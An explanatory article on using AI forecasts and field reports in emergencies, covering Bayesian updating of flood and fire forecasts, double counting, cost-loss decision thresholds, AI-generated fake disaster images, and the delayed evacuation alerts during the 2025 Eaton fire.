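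On 23 November 2016, staff at Great Smoky Mountains National Park in Tennessee found a small fire 5.5 miles from the city of Gatlinburg. They thought it was not severe, planned to contain it within 410 acres and did not tell the city's fire department. Five days later, high winds drove it across at least 7,000 acres within hours, and fourteen people died. Lambert and colleagues list inaccurate predictions of the fire's spread among the causes, along with broken communications and slow ways of warning the public. No AI forecast was to blame, but a better forecast would have helped only if the park had passed it on.

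### Choosing between several fires

Spread forecasts can also help officials decide where each crew would do most good when many fires burn at once and there are too few crews. A team including Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington published a method for this in 2026. According to Falconer, a learned model predicts how each fire will develop over two weeks under different levels of suppression, and a mathematical optimiser then recommends how to divide the crews.

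This can work better than sending everybody to the largest fire. The table illustrates why, using made-up predictions of how many homes each fire will destroy.

| Fire | No crews | One crew | Two crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the largest | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| B | 40 | 15 | 12 |
| C | 20 | 18 | 17 |

With two crews available, sending both to fire A saves 10 homes, and sending both to fire B saves 28. Sending one to each is best, saving 5 + 25 = 30. The choice depends on how many more homes each crew would save at each fire, which is hard to see from a map of fire sizes.

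It is also hard to learn from past fires because officials usually send the most crews to the most dangerous ones, so the records show more damage where there were more crews. A model naively trained on these records would predict that crews make fires worse. Any system like this has to separate the effect of the crews from the reasons officials sent them. Otherwise, the optimiser will make confident recommendations based on wrong estimates.

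Jason Fallon, who heads fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Axios that this research could help with decisions but that nobody yet knows how much. He said a model might not know that the people at the end of a road have no vehicles and will need help to leave. If fire C in the example above threatens that road, the best place for a crew might be the fire where it would save the fewest homes. Someone from the local fire station could tell the planners about these residents, but the planners need somewhere to enter that information.

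### Why a forecast loses touch

AI forecasts can lose touch with events partly because extremes are rare. The US Government Accountability Office, in a report that Falconer cites, warns that limited data on rare events can limit AI forecasts of extreme wildfires. Suppose 10 fires in every 1,000 grow explosively. A model that always predicts ordinary growth will be right 99% of the time but will miss every explosive fire. The Center's score for rapid intensification avoids this problem because a forecaster who never predicts it scores zero. Fire agencies should ask for a similar score before they trust overall accuracy figures.

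Learned models can forecast some rare events, such as hurricanes. Experts have reviewed the tracks and strengths of thousands of storms, and the DeepMind model learned from those records. Boussioux says that much of the data needed to forecast fires is missing or badly organised, so better records might improve fire forecasts more than a more advanced model would.

A second problem is that a model can leave out how fire spreads through a town. Fire analysts built most spread models for grass, brush and forest, and the standard American classification of fuels lists built-up land among the types that do not burn. When a fire enters a suburb, as the Eaton fire did, burning houses can ignite the houses next to them and throw embers far downwind. A model that treats those streets as bare ground may show the fire stopping at the edge of town.

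Even a sound model can give a wrong forecast when its inputs are missing or late. In the flood example, branches caught against a bridge pier could hold back the river and raise the water upstream. A river model can't account for the blockage unless a gauge detects its effect or someone enters the crew's report.

Truing up, which means correcting a running model with fresh observations, solves part of this problem. Hurricane forecasters do it routinely because the main American physics-based model takes so long to run that its noon results arrive about an hour after the National Hurricane Center has to publish its noon forecast. Forecasters therefore take the run from six hours earlier, compare its predicted noon position with the storm's real one, and shift the whole track to match. If the storm is 20 miles east of the prediction, they move the later positions 20 miles east too.

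A team can do the same with a river forecast. Suppose a model run at midnight predicted that the water at the town's bridge would reach 3.6 metres by 1:00 a.m. and keep rising 20 centimetres an hour, but at 1:00 the gauge reads 3.9. The original forecast reaches the closing level of 4.0 metres at 3:00. The corrected forecast reaches it at 1:30, which leaves police half an hour to close the bridge instead of two hours. But if a blockage caused the extra 30 centimetres, the water may also be rising faster than the model assumes. Shifting the forecast upwards doesn't correct the rate, so the team should check the gauge again well before 1:30.

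Fresh observations seem to improve forecasts. The Center's official track forecasts from 2021 to 2025 were more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in effect, and its staff think this is because aircraft were collecting more data at those times. Storms close enough to threaten the coast may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the aircraft.

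Strong wind can ground aircraft just when analysts need their observations to correct a fire forecast, as happened at the Eaton fire. Some errors also remain after the forecast is scaled to match observations. If a fire in dry grass covers 1.5 miles in an hour when the model predicted one, an analyst can multiply the predicted speed by 1.5. But if the model predicts a speed of zero through a street of houses, multiplying by 1.5 still gives zero. Someone then has to change how the model describes the street, or stop using the forecast there and rely on the crews.

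A commander therefore needs to see how old the model's data is, what the model leaves out, and how far its last prediction was from what happened. A forecast that was off by half a mile when checked an hour ago may still be useful, but not if the commander sees only a clean line on the map, with no sign of that error. How much weight to give the forecast against a crew's report is a separate question.

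### AI summaries of what is happening

Some AI tools describe the present instead of predicting the future, condensing images, calls and radio messages into something a busy commander can read. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* describes CLARKE, a system that searches drone images for damaged buildings and roads. A drone team can bring back 350 gigabytes of images, more than anybody could look through in time. Thomas Manzini, a researcher at Texas A&M University and a firefighter, helped develop CLARKE, and responders used it in Florida and Pennsylvania after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024.

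In exercises in Florida, emergency managers told Manzini's team that they were open to using results that were 50% accurate if they arrived within a day. Manzini had expected them to worry about errors. But results with that accuracy can still be useful. If a system sorts houses into four grades of damage, guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, and many of the system's mistakes may be only one grade out. A manager deciding which neighbourhood to visit first needs only a rough count of the wrecked houses in each, and random errors tend to cancel out over a few hundred houses.

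Manzini's team found that poor sensors and blurred images caused more trouble than differences in income between neighbourhoods. If the drone photographed one district through haze, the system could misjudge the whole district in the same direction, and because those errors share a cause, they wouldn't cancel out. An accuracy of 50% would also be far too low for deciding that a particular house is empty.

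Written summaries of field reports are riskier, because a reader can't judge a sentence's reliability at a glance as she might judge a blurred photograph's. Comparable scores for them are hard to find, because somebody first has to decide which facts a summary should have contained, whereas a hurricane forecast can be checked against the path the storm took.

An agency could do this with the log of a past incident. Suppose experienced officers read an hour of messages from the Ridge Road fire and list ten facts that a commander needed. The AI summary contains eight statements. Seven match facts on the list, so the summary omits three of the ten. The eighth, that Ridge Road is closed, has no basis in any message. If only three of the seven correct statements include the time and source of the original report, the summary has also lost the provenance of the other four.

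Which of these errors matters most depends on the decision. The invented closure could send residents the wrong way. Leaving out the dry gardens farther east could delay the warning for Zone 13. A missing time is easier to overlook, because the statement may have been true earlier. If the summary omits sources, it can also report a resident's call and the crew's radio message about the same fire as two fires.

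Human staff make all these mistakes too, as the chain from Ridge Road showed, so the fair test is to have people summarise the same hour of messages as the AI and score both summaries. An agency should also measure how long a commander takes to trace a statement back to its original message. If each statement links to the recording or transcript behind it, she can check the two or three that her decision depends on. The summary should also list the areas nobody has reported from, since a reader may otherwise assume they are safe.

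Manzini thinks that generative AI is most promising before and between disasters, for instance for writing training materials. He hopes it will later combine many sources into one picture for commanders. Current systems struggle to do this even with images, because satellite and drone photographs of the same street differ in scale and detail, and bad weather may ground the drone. A person can usually tell that both photographs show the same collapsed roof.

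## How should a forecast and a field report be combined when neither settles the matter?

A team can use probability theory to combine a forecast with a field report without first agreeing on which to believe. The team starts with the forecast's probability and raises or lowers it depending on how well the report fits each possibility. The calculation is short, but it is harder to judge whether two reports are independent and what it means when no report comes. The team can often decide what to do before it has settled which source is right.

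### Updating a forecast with a crew's report

The numbers in this example are made up. At 2 a.m., a river forecast gives a 20% chance that a road bridge is flooded, with the river running over its deck. A fire crew has orders to watch the bridge and radio in if it sees water there. If the bridge is flooded, there is only a 70% chance that the crew will report it, because the night is dark and the radio channel is busy. If the bridge isn't flooded, there is a 5% chance that the crew will report water anyway, perhaps because rain has pooled on the road.

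The crew reports water on the deck. In 1,000 nights like this one, the bridge would flood on 200, and the crew would report water on 140 of those. It would also report water on 40 of the other 800 nights. The bridge would therefore be flooded on 140 of the 180 nights with a report, so the report raises the chance of flooding from the forecast's 20% to about 78%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one step. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

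new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if flooded ÷ chance of the report if not flooded)

The forecast's odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.70 ÷ 0.05 = 14. The new odds are 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, which is a probability of 3.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 78%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a report is as evidence, and false alarms affect it more than one might expect. If the crew never missed a flood, its report would raise the chance of a flood only to 83%, whereas if it still missed 30% of floods but made half as many false reports, the chance would rise to 88%.

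If a second crew, watching separately and just as reliable, also reports water, the odds become 3.5 × 14 = 49 to 1, a probability of 98%. This step is valid only if the reports are independent, meaning that a mistake by the first crew doesn't make a mistake by the second more likely.

### What silence means

Radio silence from a crew watching the bridge is also evidence. The chance of silence is 30% if the bridge is flooded and 95% if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.32 and the chance of flooding falls from 20% to about 7%. If nobody is watching the bridge, the radio will be silent either way, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of flooding stays at 20%.

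Both cases may look the same on a shared map, because the bridge has no entry in either. A commander therefore needs to know which places someone is watching and whether that person's radio works.

Calls from the public are harder to interpret because nobody knows who is watching. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, studied street-flood reports to New York City's 311 line after Hurricane Ida in 2021. About four hours into the storm, the city had received reports from 177 of its 2,221 census tracts. Reports came from another 346 tracts in the following days. Without further assumptions, the city could not have distinguished a dry tract from a flooded one where nobody had called.

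Agostini and colleagues assumed that neighbouring tracts tend to flood together. If a tract has no reports of flooding but all its neighbours do, it has probably flooded too. They also estimated how likely residents of different kinds of neighbourhood were to report a flood, and found higher rates where more residents were white, owned their homes or had higher incomes. A city that sends crews only where people call will therefore tend to neglect poorer districts.

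The effect on a single decision can be large. Suppose two districts each have a 20% chance of flooding and neither has called. In the first, residents would report 90% of floods, so silence lowers the chance to about 2%. In the second, they would report 30%, and the chance is still about 15%. A spare crew should go to the second. (These figures assume no false reports, as the New York model does.)

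The model predicted later reports better than simpler methods did. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a flooded tract where nobody called would count as dry in that test as well.

### Hearing the same report twice

Double counting means treating repeated or derived copies of one observation as independent evidence. Suppose the second message about the bridge comes from a police officer who heard the crew on the radio. The message adds no new evidence, so the chance of flooding stays at 78%. If the team mistakes it for a second sighting and multiplies the odds by 14 again, its estimate rises to 98%.

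Engineers who connect networks of sensors have the same problem. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, also call it rumour propagation, because data can circulate back to the member that sent it. In an emergency, a crew's message might go to the operations centre, into an AI summary, and back to the crew's chief, who mistakes it for independent confirmation.

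Reports can also be partly dependent. Suppose both crews looked at the bridge, but the same pool of rainwater could fool them both, so that when one makes a false report, the other does too half the time. Of the 140 flooded nights on which the first crew reports water, the second agrees on 98. Of the 40 dry nights on which the first crew reports water, the second agrees on 20, instead of the 2 expected if their errors were independent. When both crews report water, the chance of flooding is then 98 ÷ 118, or 83%, which is much closer to the 78% for one crew than to the 98% for two independent crews.

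Opinions are easier to double count than sightings. Imagine that two officers have each seen the 20% forecast, each has heard from a different crew, and each now puts the chance of flooding at 78%. Multiplying their odds gives 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, or about 92%. This is too low, because both opinions already include the forecast and its doubts now count twice. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the correction for two independent opinions that start from the same probability π:

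combined odds = first odds × second odds × (1 − π) ÷ π

With π at 20%, this gives odds of 12.25 × 4 = 49 to 1, or 98%, the same as updating the forecast with both reports directly. But if both officers had heard from the same crew, the correct probability would be 78%. The officers' numbers are the same in both cases, so it is better to ask each officer what they heard than how sure they are.

### Two estimates that may share an error

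Some forecasts predict a quantity, such as the highest level a river will reach. Suppose one model predicts 6.0 metres and another 6.8, each with a typical error of 0.5 metres. If their errors are independent, the best estimate is the average, 6.4 metres, and its typical error shrinks to 0.5 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.35 metres, because the two errors will sometimes cancel.

The models' errors cancel less if both models use the same rainfall forecast. Their predictions differ by 0.8 metres, so neither model is a copy of the other, but both predictions could still be too low if the forecast contained too little rain. The team may not know how much of the error the models share.

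Covariance intersection is a cautious rule for this situation. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, review its use in navigation and tracking. For a single quantity, the rule is

1 ÷ E² = w ÷ E₁² + (1 − w) ÷ E₂²

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the two estimates, E is the combined error, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses to make E small. The formula for independent estimates is the same without the weights. Because the weights add up to 1, the two estimates together can never count for more than one full piece of evidence.

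For the two crest estimates, every choice of the weight w gives an error of 0.5 metres. Equal weights again give a combined estimate of 6.4 metres, but the team claims no extra precision. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, treats the gap between the cautious and independent answers as the precision lost by not knowing how the sources depend on each other, which is a reason to find out.

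Forsling and colleagues show that the rule never understates the combined error, as long as each source's stated error isn't too small. In one dimension, this guarantee sacrifices useful information. If the second model's error were 1 metre, the rule would keep the first estimate and ignore the second.

Covariance intersection does better when the sources are precise in different directions. If a helicopter crew can place a stranded boat to within 10 metres north to south but only 100 metres east to west, and a crew on the bank can do the reverse, the method places the boat to within about 14 metres in both directions. Treating the reports as independent would give 10 metres.

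Neither formula fits if the models describe different events. The 6.0-metre forecast might assume that an upstream embankment will fail and release water over farmland, while the 6.8-metre forecast assumes that it will hold. The crest will then be near one figure or the other. Tammet and colleagues explain that averaging probabilities is correct when only one of the alternatives applies and nobody knows which.

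The table shows how this changes the chance that the river tops a 7.0-metre embankment in town, assuming bell-shaped errors and, in the last row, equally likely scenarios.

| How the two estimates are related | Error around 6.4 m | Chance of a crest above 7.0 m |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.35 m | 4.5% |
| Unknown dependence, cautious rule | 0.5 m | 12% |
| Two scenarios, one of which will happen | 0.64 m | 18% |

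All three rows have the same average and begin with the same two forecasts. A shared map that showed only "6.4 m" would hide a fourfold difference in risk.

### Data assimilation

Weather centres continually combine forecasts and observations, using a method called data assimilation. The *Fact sheet* from ECMWF, the European weather centre, explains that they need both because observations contain errors and leave large gaps, while a short-range forecast carries information from earlier observations into those gaps. The centre adjusts the forecast to fit the latest observations and starts the next forecast from the result.

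How far a field report should move a forecast depends on how reliable each one is. Suppose a model predicts a river level of 3.6 metres at 1 a.m., with an error of 0.2 metres, and a crew reads 3.9 metres off a gauge board at that time, with an error of 0.1 metres. Each number's weight is 1 ÷ error², so the crew's reading gets four times the weight of the model's prediction. The corrected level is 0.2 × 3.6 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.84 metres.

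The model then runs forward from 3.84 metres and predicts 4.04 metres at 2 a.m. By then its error has grown again, to, say, 0.15 metres. If the crew reads 4.20, the corrected level is about 4.15. The team has now corrected the model upwards twice, which suggests that the river is rising faster than the model assumes.

Correcting a forecast with observations helps less the further ahead the forecast extends. *Improvement of Flood Extent Representation with Remote Sensing Data and Data Assimilation* (2021) tested a French river model that is corrected this way. Around the peak of a flood in February 2021, its forecasts, which extended up to 19 hours ahead, became less accurate with time and predicted the peak too late and too low. The error reached a metre at the town of Marmande.

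In *Can assimilation of crowdsourced data in hydrological modelling improve flood prediction?*, Mazzoleni, Verlaan and colleagues (2017) tested whether readings from residents could improve flood predictions, using models of four rivers in Britain, Italy and Luxembourg. No real readings were available, so they generated artificial ones that contained random errors and arrived at irregular times. These improved the predictions, and their accuracy mattered much more than how regularly they arrived. An emergency service could reasonably conclude that one careful reading is worth more than several hurried ones, though the test did not include shared mistakes, such as residents all misreading the same faded gauge board in the same way.

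Weather centres also discard some observations. According to training slides from ECMWF (2016), the centre looks for duplicate reports to prevent double counting, and can reject readings that are too far from what the model expected. With thousands of instruments, a single strange reading is usually a fault, but a town may have only one crew at the river. If that crew reads 5.0 metres when the model expects 3.6, a filter like this would discard the reading, even if debris had just blocked the bridge and raised the water. Somebody should call the crew before discarding their reading.

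### Deciding before everyone agrees

The cost-loss rule tells a decision-maker how sure to be before acting. If closing the bridge costs C whether or not it floods, and leaving it open during a flood costs L, then leaving it open costs p × L on average, where p is the chance of flooding. Closing is cheaper when p × L is more than C, so the rule is to act when

p > C ÷ L

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an earlier Google DeepMind AI weather model, traces this reasoning to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

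Suppose closing the bridge for the night costs $20,000 in delays and staff time, and leaving it open during a flood costs $400,000 on average, counting the risk to drivers. Closing the bridge then has the lower expected cost if the probability of a flood is above 5%.

| Evidence | Chance of flooding | Average loss if the bridge stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only, or silence with nobody watching | 20% | $80,000 |
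| One crew reports water | 78% | $311,000 |
| Two independent crews report water | 98% | $392,000 |
| One crew's report and a relayed copy | 78% | $311,000 |
| Silence from a crew that is watching | 7% | $29,000 |

The bridge should close in every case, because each average loss is more than $20,000. The commander doesn't need to wait for the crew, because the chance of flooding will still be above 5% whatever the crew reports. A forecaster who puts the chance of flooding at 7% and an operations chief who puts it at 98% can agree to close the bridge before they resolve their disagreement.

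The crew's report still matters for other decisions. Moving frail people out of a nearby care home at night is dangerous, so its manager might not act until the chance of flooding reaches 50%. She should wait for the crew if there is time, because the forecast alone puts the chance below her threshold and one report would raise it above. The crew's news could also allow the bridge to reopen. If a second, independent crew was watching and also reported nothing, the chance of flooding would fall to about 2%.

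Sometimes the team does have to settle how its sources are related. Suppose officials would evacuate the street behind the 7.0-metre embankment if the risk reached 5%. They would leave people in their homes if the two crest forecasts were independent, but evacuate in the other two cases. If nobody can find out which case applies before the deadline, evacuating is safer, although it will sometimes prove unnecessary.

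For the rule to work, L should include only the losses that closing would prevent, and C should include new dangers, such as a longer drive for ambulances. If these dangers doubled C to $40,000, the threshold would rise to 10%, and the bridge would stay open if a watching crew reported nothing. The forecast also has to be calibrated, meaning that bridges with a 20% forecast flood about one time in five. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states this condition and avoids using C ÷ L directly as a working threshold for its own forecasts.

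Published scores can make a forecast look more useful than it would be to a commander. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes an AI model for forecasting heavy rain up to six hours ahead, measures how much money the model's forecasts could save compared with always or never acting. Like *GenCast*, it tries every probability threshold and reports the best result, but a commander has to choose a threshold before the rain falls.

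The simple rule also leaves out the option of deciding later. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) includes it: the bridge manager can close the bridge now, or keep it open, collect more data and decide again. At each step, a computer updates the estimated condition of the bridge with Bayes' theorem, simulates what the sensors might show next, and chooses the warning threshold with the lowest expected cost. Waiting is worthwhile when new information will arrive soon and little can go wrong before it does. For instance, if the water could not reach the deck before 4 a.m., a commander at 2 a.m. could wait for the crew's next report.

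Li and colleagues tested their method on two bridges, one with a cracking steel member and the other with failing cables, and in both cases it triggered warnings before severe consequences. Such damage builds up more slowly than a flood, and those bridges had sensors. The method would be harder to use on a bridge that has no sensors and is observed only by a fire crew.

### False reports

The Bayes' rule calculation already accounts for honest mistakes by including a 5% chance of a false report. People who make up reports on purpose are a bigger problem, because they can choose what to report and when.

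One night in December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in northwest England. A photograph that appeared to show severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. The bridge was intact, but according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), Network Rail stopped trains over it for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, affecting 32 passenger and freight services.

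Nobody has publicly established where the picture came from. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) records the case as an incident caused by generative AI, but the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) reports only that people suspect AI and that no formal investigation had begun by 17 December.

Stopping the trains would have been right even if rail officials doubted the photograph, though they may have taken it at face value, as Futurism's *Train Stopping* reports. If a train falling from a broken bridge is more than a hundred times as bad as 32 disrupted services, the cost-loss rule favors stopping at a 1% chance that the photograph is real. This photograph was more doubtful than most because earthquakes this small rarely damage bridges.

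A low threshold makes a railway easy to fool, and anybody with a phone could stop the trains again the next week. Raising the threshold would be dangerous, so the better defence is a faster check, such as a trackside camera or a call to the last driver who crossed. With a faster check, the same photograph might stop the trains for only ten minutes.

Frequent fakes would also make residents' genuine reports much less useful as warnings. In the bridge example, suppose people send in fake pictures so often that the chance of a false report on a dry night rises from 5% to 35%. The likelihood ratio then falls from 14 to 2, and a report raises the chance of flooding from 20% to only 33%.

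Fake images can be double counted too. Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* (2025) found that five large British news organisations had published pictures of earthquake damage that were very likely AI-made. Four used the same two images and credited them to the social network X, and *The Times* used one of the two without a credit. An analyst who saw all five outlets' coverage might have thought that five newsrooms had confirmed the damage.

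Forecasts can also be fake. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) describes a wave of made-up posts about severe weather, including viral videos with alarming alerts for individual American states. Teams should therefore get forecasts directly from the service that issues them.

Some false reports involve no lie. In July 2026, police in Waco, Texas, warned residents about AI-generated crime alerts after one reported that an officer had been shot (Leh, 2026, *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts*). The event was a training exercise in which nobody was shot, but the alert left that out.

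AI can also help sort reports. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, gave a language model more than 200,000 posts about six earthquakes, along with official estimates of how severe the impact was likely to be in each place. The model scored each post from 1 to 5 for plausibility and from 0 to 100 for its confidence in that score. The system then wrote separate reports for different combinations of the two scores, so that an analyst could review surprising but possibly important claims apart from the expected ones.

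This scoring could have flagged the Lancaster photograph, since serious damage would not fit the estimate for such a small earthquake. But the score partly measures agreement with the official estimate, so a commander who keeps only the plausible posts and then treats them as support for the estimate has counted the estimate twice. Douglas and colleagues say that a true report can differ from the estimate, and they don't treat the estimate as the truth. They tested whether the scores varied and changed the reports, which is much easier than testing whether the scores were right.

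### What provenance can fix

A report's provenance is the record of where it came from, when, and through whom. For a crew's message, it could be as short as "Engine 4, at the east end, saw water on the deck at 1:52", with a reference number that stays attached when others pass the message on. If the police officer's message carried the same number, the team would know at once that it was a copy.

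Two different messages can also share a source. Suppose one analyst expects the bridge to flood because of a gauge reading and a rainfall forecast, and another because of the same gauge reading and a dam operator's plan to release water. The gauge has a 90% chance of being right, and the rainfall forecast and the release plan have an 80% chance each, so each argument has a 72% chance of holding up. If the arguments were independent, the chance that at least one held up would be 92%. Because both depend on the gauge, the chance is actually 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2), or about 86%. Tammet and colleagues give the general formula, which requires the identity of the shared premise as well as the two percentages. They also show that with three or more arguments, comparing them in pairs isn't enough.

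Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck developed a way for sensor networks to track such dependencies automatically while limiting the data they store. A team with similar records can use the more precise formulas when its sources are independent and the cautious rule for sources it can't trace.

Comparing timestamps resolves another group of disagreements. "No water at 1:10" and "water on the deck at 1:52" are probably both true if the river is rising. The record needs the time of the sighting, because the message can reach the operations centre much later.

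Showing the disagreement helps with the rest. If the map shows the 6.0-metre and 6.8-metre forecasts separately, with the assumptions behind each, someone can ask whether the embankment upstream is still standing. A crew could find out in minutes, which would be more useful than averaging the forecasts. Each agency can also apply its own threshold to the separate figures.

Provenance doesn't reveal every problem. Two crews with perfect records can still mistake the same puddle for a flood, and a forger can invent a time and place. A frightened resident may also send a real photograph without either, so a team that ignored all reports without provenance would lose some of its best early warnings. It is more sensible to give these reports less weight and send someone to look.

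### The probabilities that responders lack

The weakest part of the method is the source of the 70% and 5% figures. Emergency services rarely have such figures. Usually nobody records how often a crew that was watching failed to report a flood, because a missed report leaves no message to file.

Data are scarce even on response times, which are much easier to record than the accuracy of reports. Wallner and colleagues believe that their log of the 2024 flood in Austria is the first published baseline for such times from a working volunteer fire service.

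Records of past disasters also have gaps, which can make the starting probability too low. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) compared Italy's register of damage with satellite images and found that the register misses about three-quarters of the cases, counted by province and event, in which satellites detected flood water. *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* (2026) found in simulations that models trained on incomplete records underestimate landslide frequency by a factor of three to four. Adding a small set of more thoroughly checked locations corrected most of this error, but the resulting probabilities were still too extreme to use directly in risk calculations.

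An emergency service could collect its own figures from exercises and past incidents by comparing what crews reported with what investigators later established. Collecting enough cases for a precise estimate would take time. If crews reported 7 of 10 known floods, for example, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Rough numbers are often good enough, however. Suppose the crew at the bridge is much less reliable than in the example and reports water on 50% of flooded nights and 20% of dry ones. A report of water then raises the chance of flooding to 38% instead of 78%, and the bridge still closes.

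The decision to reopen the bridge is more sensitive to how reliably the crew reports floods. With a false-report rate of 5%, hearing nothing from the crew lowers the chance of flooding to the 5% threshold only if they would have reported at least 80% of floods. The commander therefore only needs to judge whether this crew, in this darkness and on this radio channel, would have told her about a flood at least four times out of five. An experienced officer can probably judge that, and if she can't, she can call the crew and ask whether the deck is dry.

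Few people will do this arithmetic during an emergency. Hou and colleagues found that the ambulance clinicians they interviewed mostly recognise a situation and follow a protocol, much like the fire commanders Klein studied. The calculation therefore belongs in the planning, months earlier, when officials can argue about costs and losses without the pressure of a flood. They could then instruct the duty officer to close the bridge when the forecast passes 5% and to reopen it only after a named crew has looked at the deck and radioed that it is dry.

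## Who knew what on the night of the Eaton fire?

On the evening of 7 January 2025, a wildfire started in Eaton Canyon, above the foothill community of Altadena. It killed 19 people. All but one died in west Altadena, according to the Los Angeles Times. Residents east of Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through the community, got their first evacuation order at 7:26 p.m. Residents west of it got theirs at 3:25 a.m., about eight hours later, with no warning beforehand. At the time, Los Angeles County had no rule that an evacuation order for one zone should trigger at least a warning for the zones beside it.

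Several official reviews have reconstructed the night, and they disagree about parts of it. Citygate, working for Los Angeles County, compiled the most detailed timeline, using dispatch logs, phone records, alert records and satellite maps. McChrystal Group published an earlier review for the county, *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), in September 2025 and amended one paragraph in May 2026.

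### Hour by hour

The table combines the two reviews. Its last two columns are partly inferred, because logs show when someone sent a message more reliably than they show who took it in.

| Time | Event | Who knew | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Wind halts firefighting aircraft | Air crews, incident command | From here on, nobody could watch the mountain slopes from above |
| 7:26 | First evacuation orders, for five Altadena zones east of Lake Avenue and two areas nearby | Command, residents of those zones | Residents west of Lake Avenue, who got no alert |
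| 9:08 to 9:52 | Fire moves a long way west across the middle of the mountain slopes | Nobody in the response; satellite maps recorded it | Command, and crews in the streets below |
| By 10:50 | Callers report fire west of Lake Avenue | Callers, dispatchers, probably the operations section chief | Unclear whether the incident commander heard |
| 11:20 | Wind in Rubio Canyon, above Altadena, turns to blow down the canyon | Nobody in the response; a weather station recorded it | Command |
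| 11:24 to 11:32 | Operations chief phones the incident commander, then texts two zones to evacuate | Both of them | The chief, apparently, that both zones had received orders at 11:08 |
| 11:49 | A battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue | The battalion chief and whoever heard the report | Residents nearby, who had no alert |
| About midnight | A security supervisor warns command of a catastrophe if the fire reaches the Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Command | Residents of west Altadena, which lies between the canyon and the laboratory |
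| 1:00 a.m. | Sheriff's deputies start evacuating streets west of Lake Avenue | Deputies, the residents they reached | The emergency operations centre, which got no request for alerts between 1:12 and 3:00 |
| 1:07 to 1:34 | Fire crosses a ridge and descends into Rubio Canyon | Nobody in the response; satellite maps recorded it | Command, and the operations chief below the ridge |
| 2:18 | Radio report that the fire is moving west along the foothills | A chief officer at the command post, who overheard it | Residents, for another 67 minutes |
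| 3:25 | Evacuation orders for 12 zones in west Altadena and the laboratory's zone | Residents who saw the alert | Anyone asleep or without a phone |
| 5:13 | Main fire front is about one block west of Lake Avenue | People in its path | Command had no satellite maps to confirm it |

The early decisions look reasonable. In 1993 the Kinneloa fire burned through the same mountains and destroyed 196 buildings. Like the Eaton fire, it pushed east first, but it never spread from house to house deep inside a community. At 6:48 p.m., about half an hour after the Eaton fire started, fire officials had the county send an advisory to 12 zones, stretching west as far as Lake Avenue. Citygate says command considered this area a large buffer, which it was for the first few hours.

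The fire then spread east, as command had expected, and burned homes in Kinneloa Mesa and the city of Sierra Madre. At 8:04 flames threatened a convalescent hospital with about 250 patients, and moving them took a large share of the available personnel. At 10:30 the county's incident commander left to lead the response to a new fire in Sylmar, and a different team took over the Eaton fire.

Command gave much of its attention to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, for about two hours after midnight, until officials decided that it faced no immediate threat. To get there from Eaton Canyon, the fire would probably have had to pass through or above west Altadena, which command had not yet warned. Neither review makes much of this, but an officer who had time to check a map might have noticed it.

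But few people had ten free minutes. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. crews and deputies were dealing with building fires at about 30 new addresses. The requests went to the operations chief, because the dispatch centre had no more units to send and had been passing emergency calls from the fire area to the chief since about 10:15 p.m. According to Los Angeles County's extract from the McChrystal review, senior fire and sheriff's officers in the field were evacuating people themselves. This saved lives but left them less time to keep track of the whole fire.

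The evacuation orders for west Altadena went out 67 minutes after command decided on them. The chief officer who overheard the radio at 2:18 worked out the zones with the county's agency representative beside him. The representative relayed them to the emergency operations centre at about 3:00, and staff there prepared the alert and sent it by 3:25. The information passed along a chain, as in the Ridge Road example, and the longest delay, about 42 minutes, was at the first step. During that delay, at 2:33, a Pasadena police officer reported a whole block on fire west of Lake Avenue.

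### The data that never reached command

Two sources recorded the fire's turn to the west while it was happening. FireGuard's satellite maps showed the fire advancing across the slopes soon after 9 p.m. and crossing into Rubio Canyon after 1 a.m. Weather stations showed the wind in Rubio Canyon shifting at 11:20 p.m. to blow straight down towards the houses. Command had neither the maps nor the station readings. It had the regional forecast, which had proved right. Each crew could feel the wind where it stood, but there was little radio traffic about it.

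According to Citygate, a forecast of the fire's spread would not have filled the gap. The models don't cover buildings, and an analyst could not have adjusted a forecast to match the actual fire because every aircraft was grounded, including the state's own observation plane.

Both points are correct, but they don't fully support the conclusion. For most of the hours that mattered to west Altadena, the fire was burning through mountain brush, where these models work. Command needed to know whether the fire was likely to come down Rubio Canyon, not which house would burn next, and the canyon is vegetation down to the first back garden. An analyst could also have corrected a model without an aircraft, using FireGuard's maps for the position of the front and weather stations for the wind.

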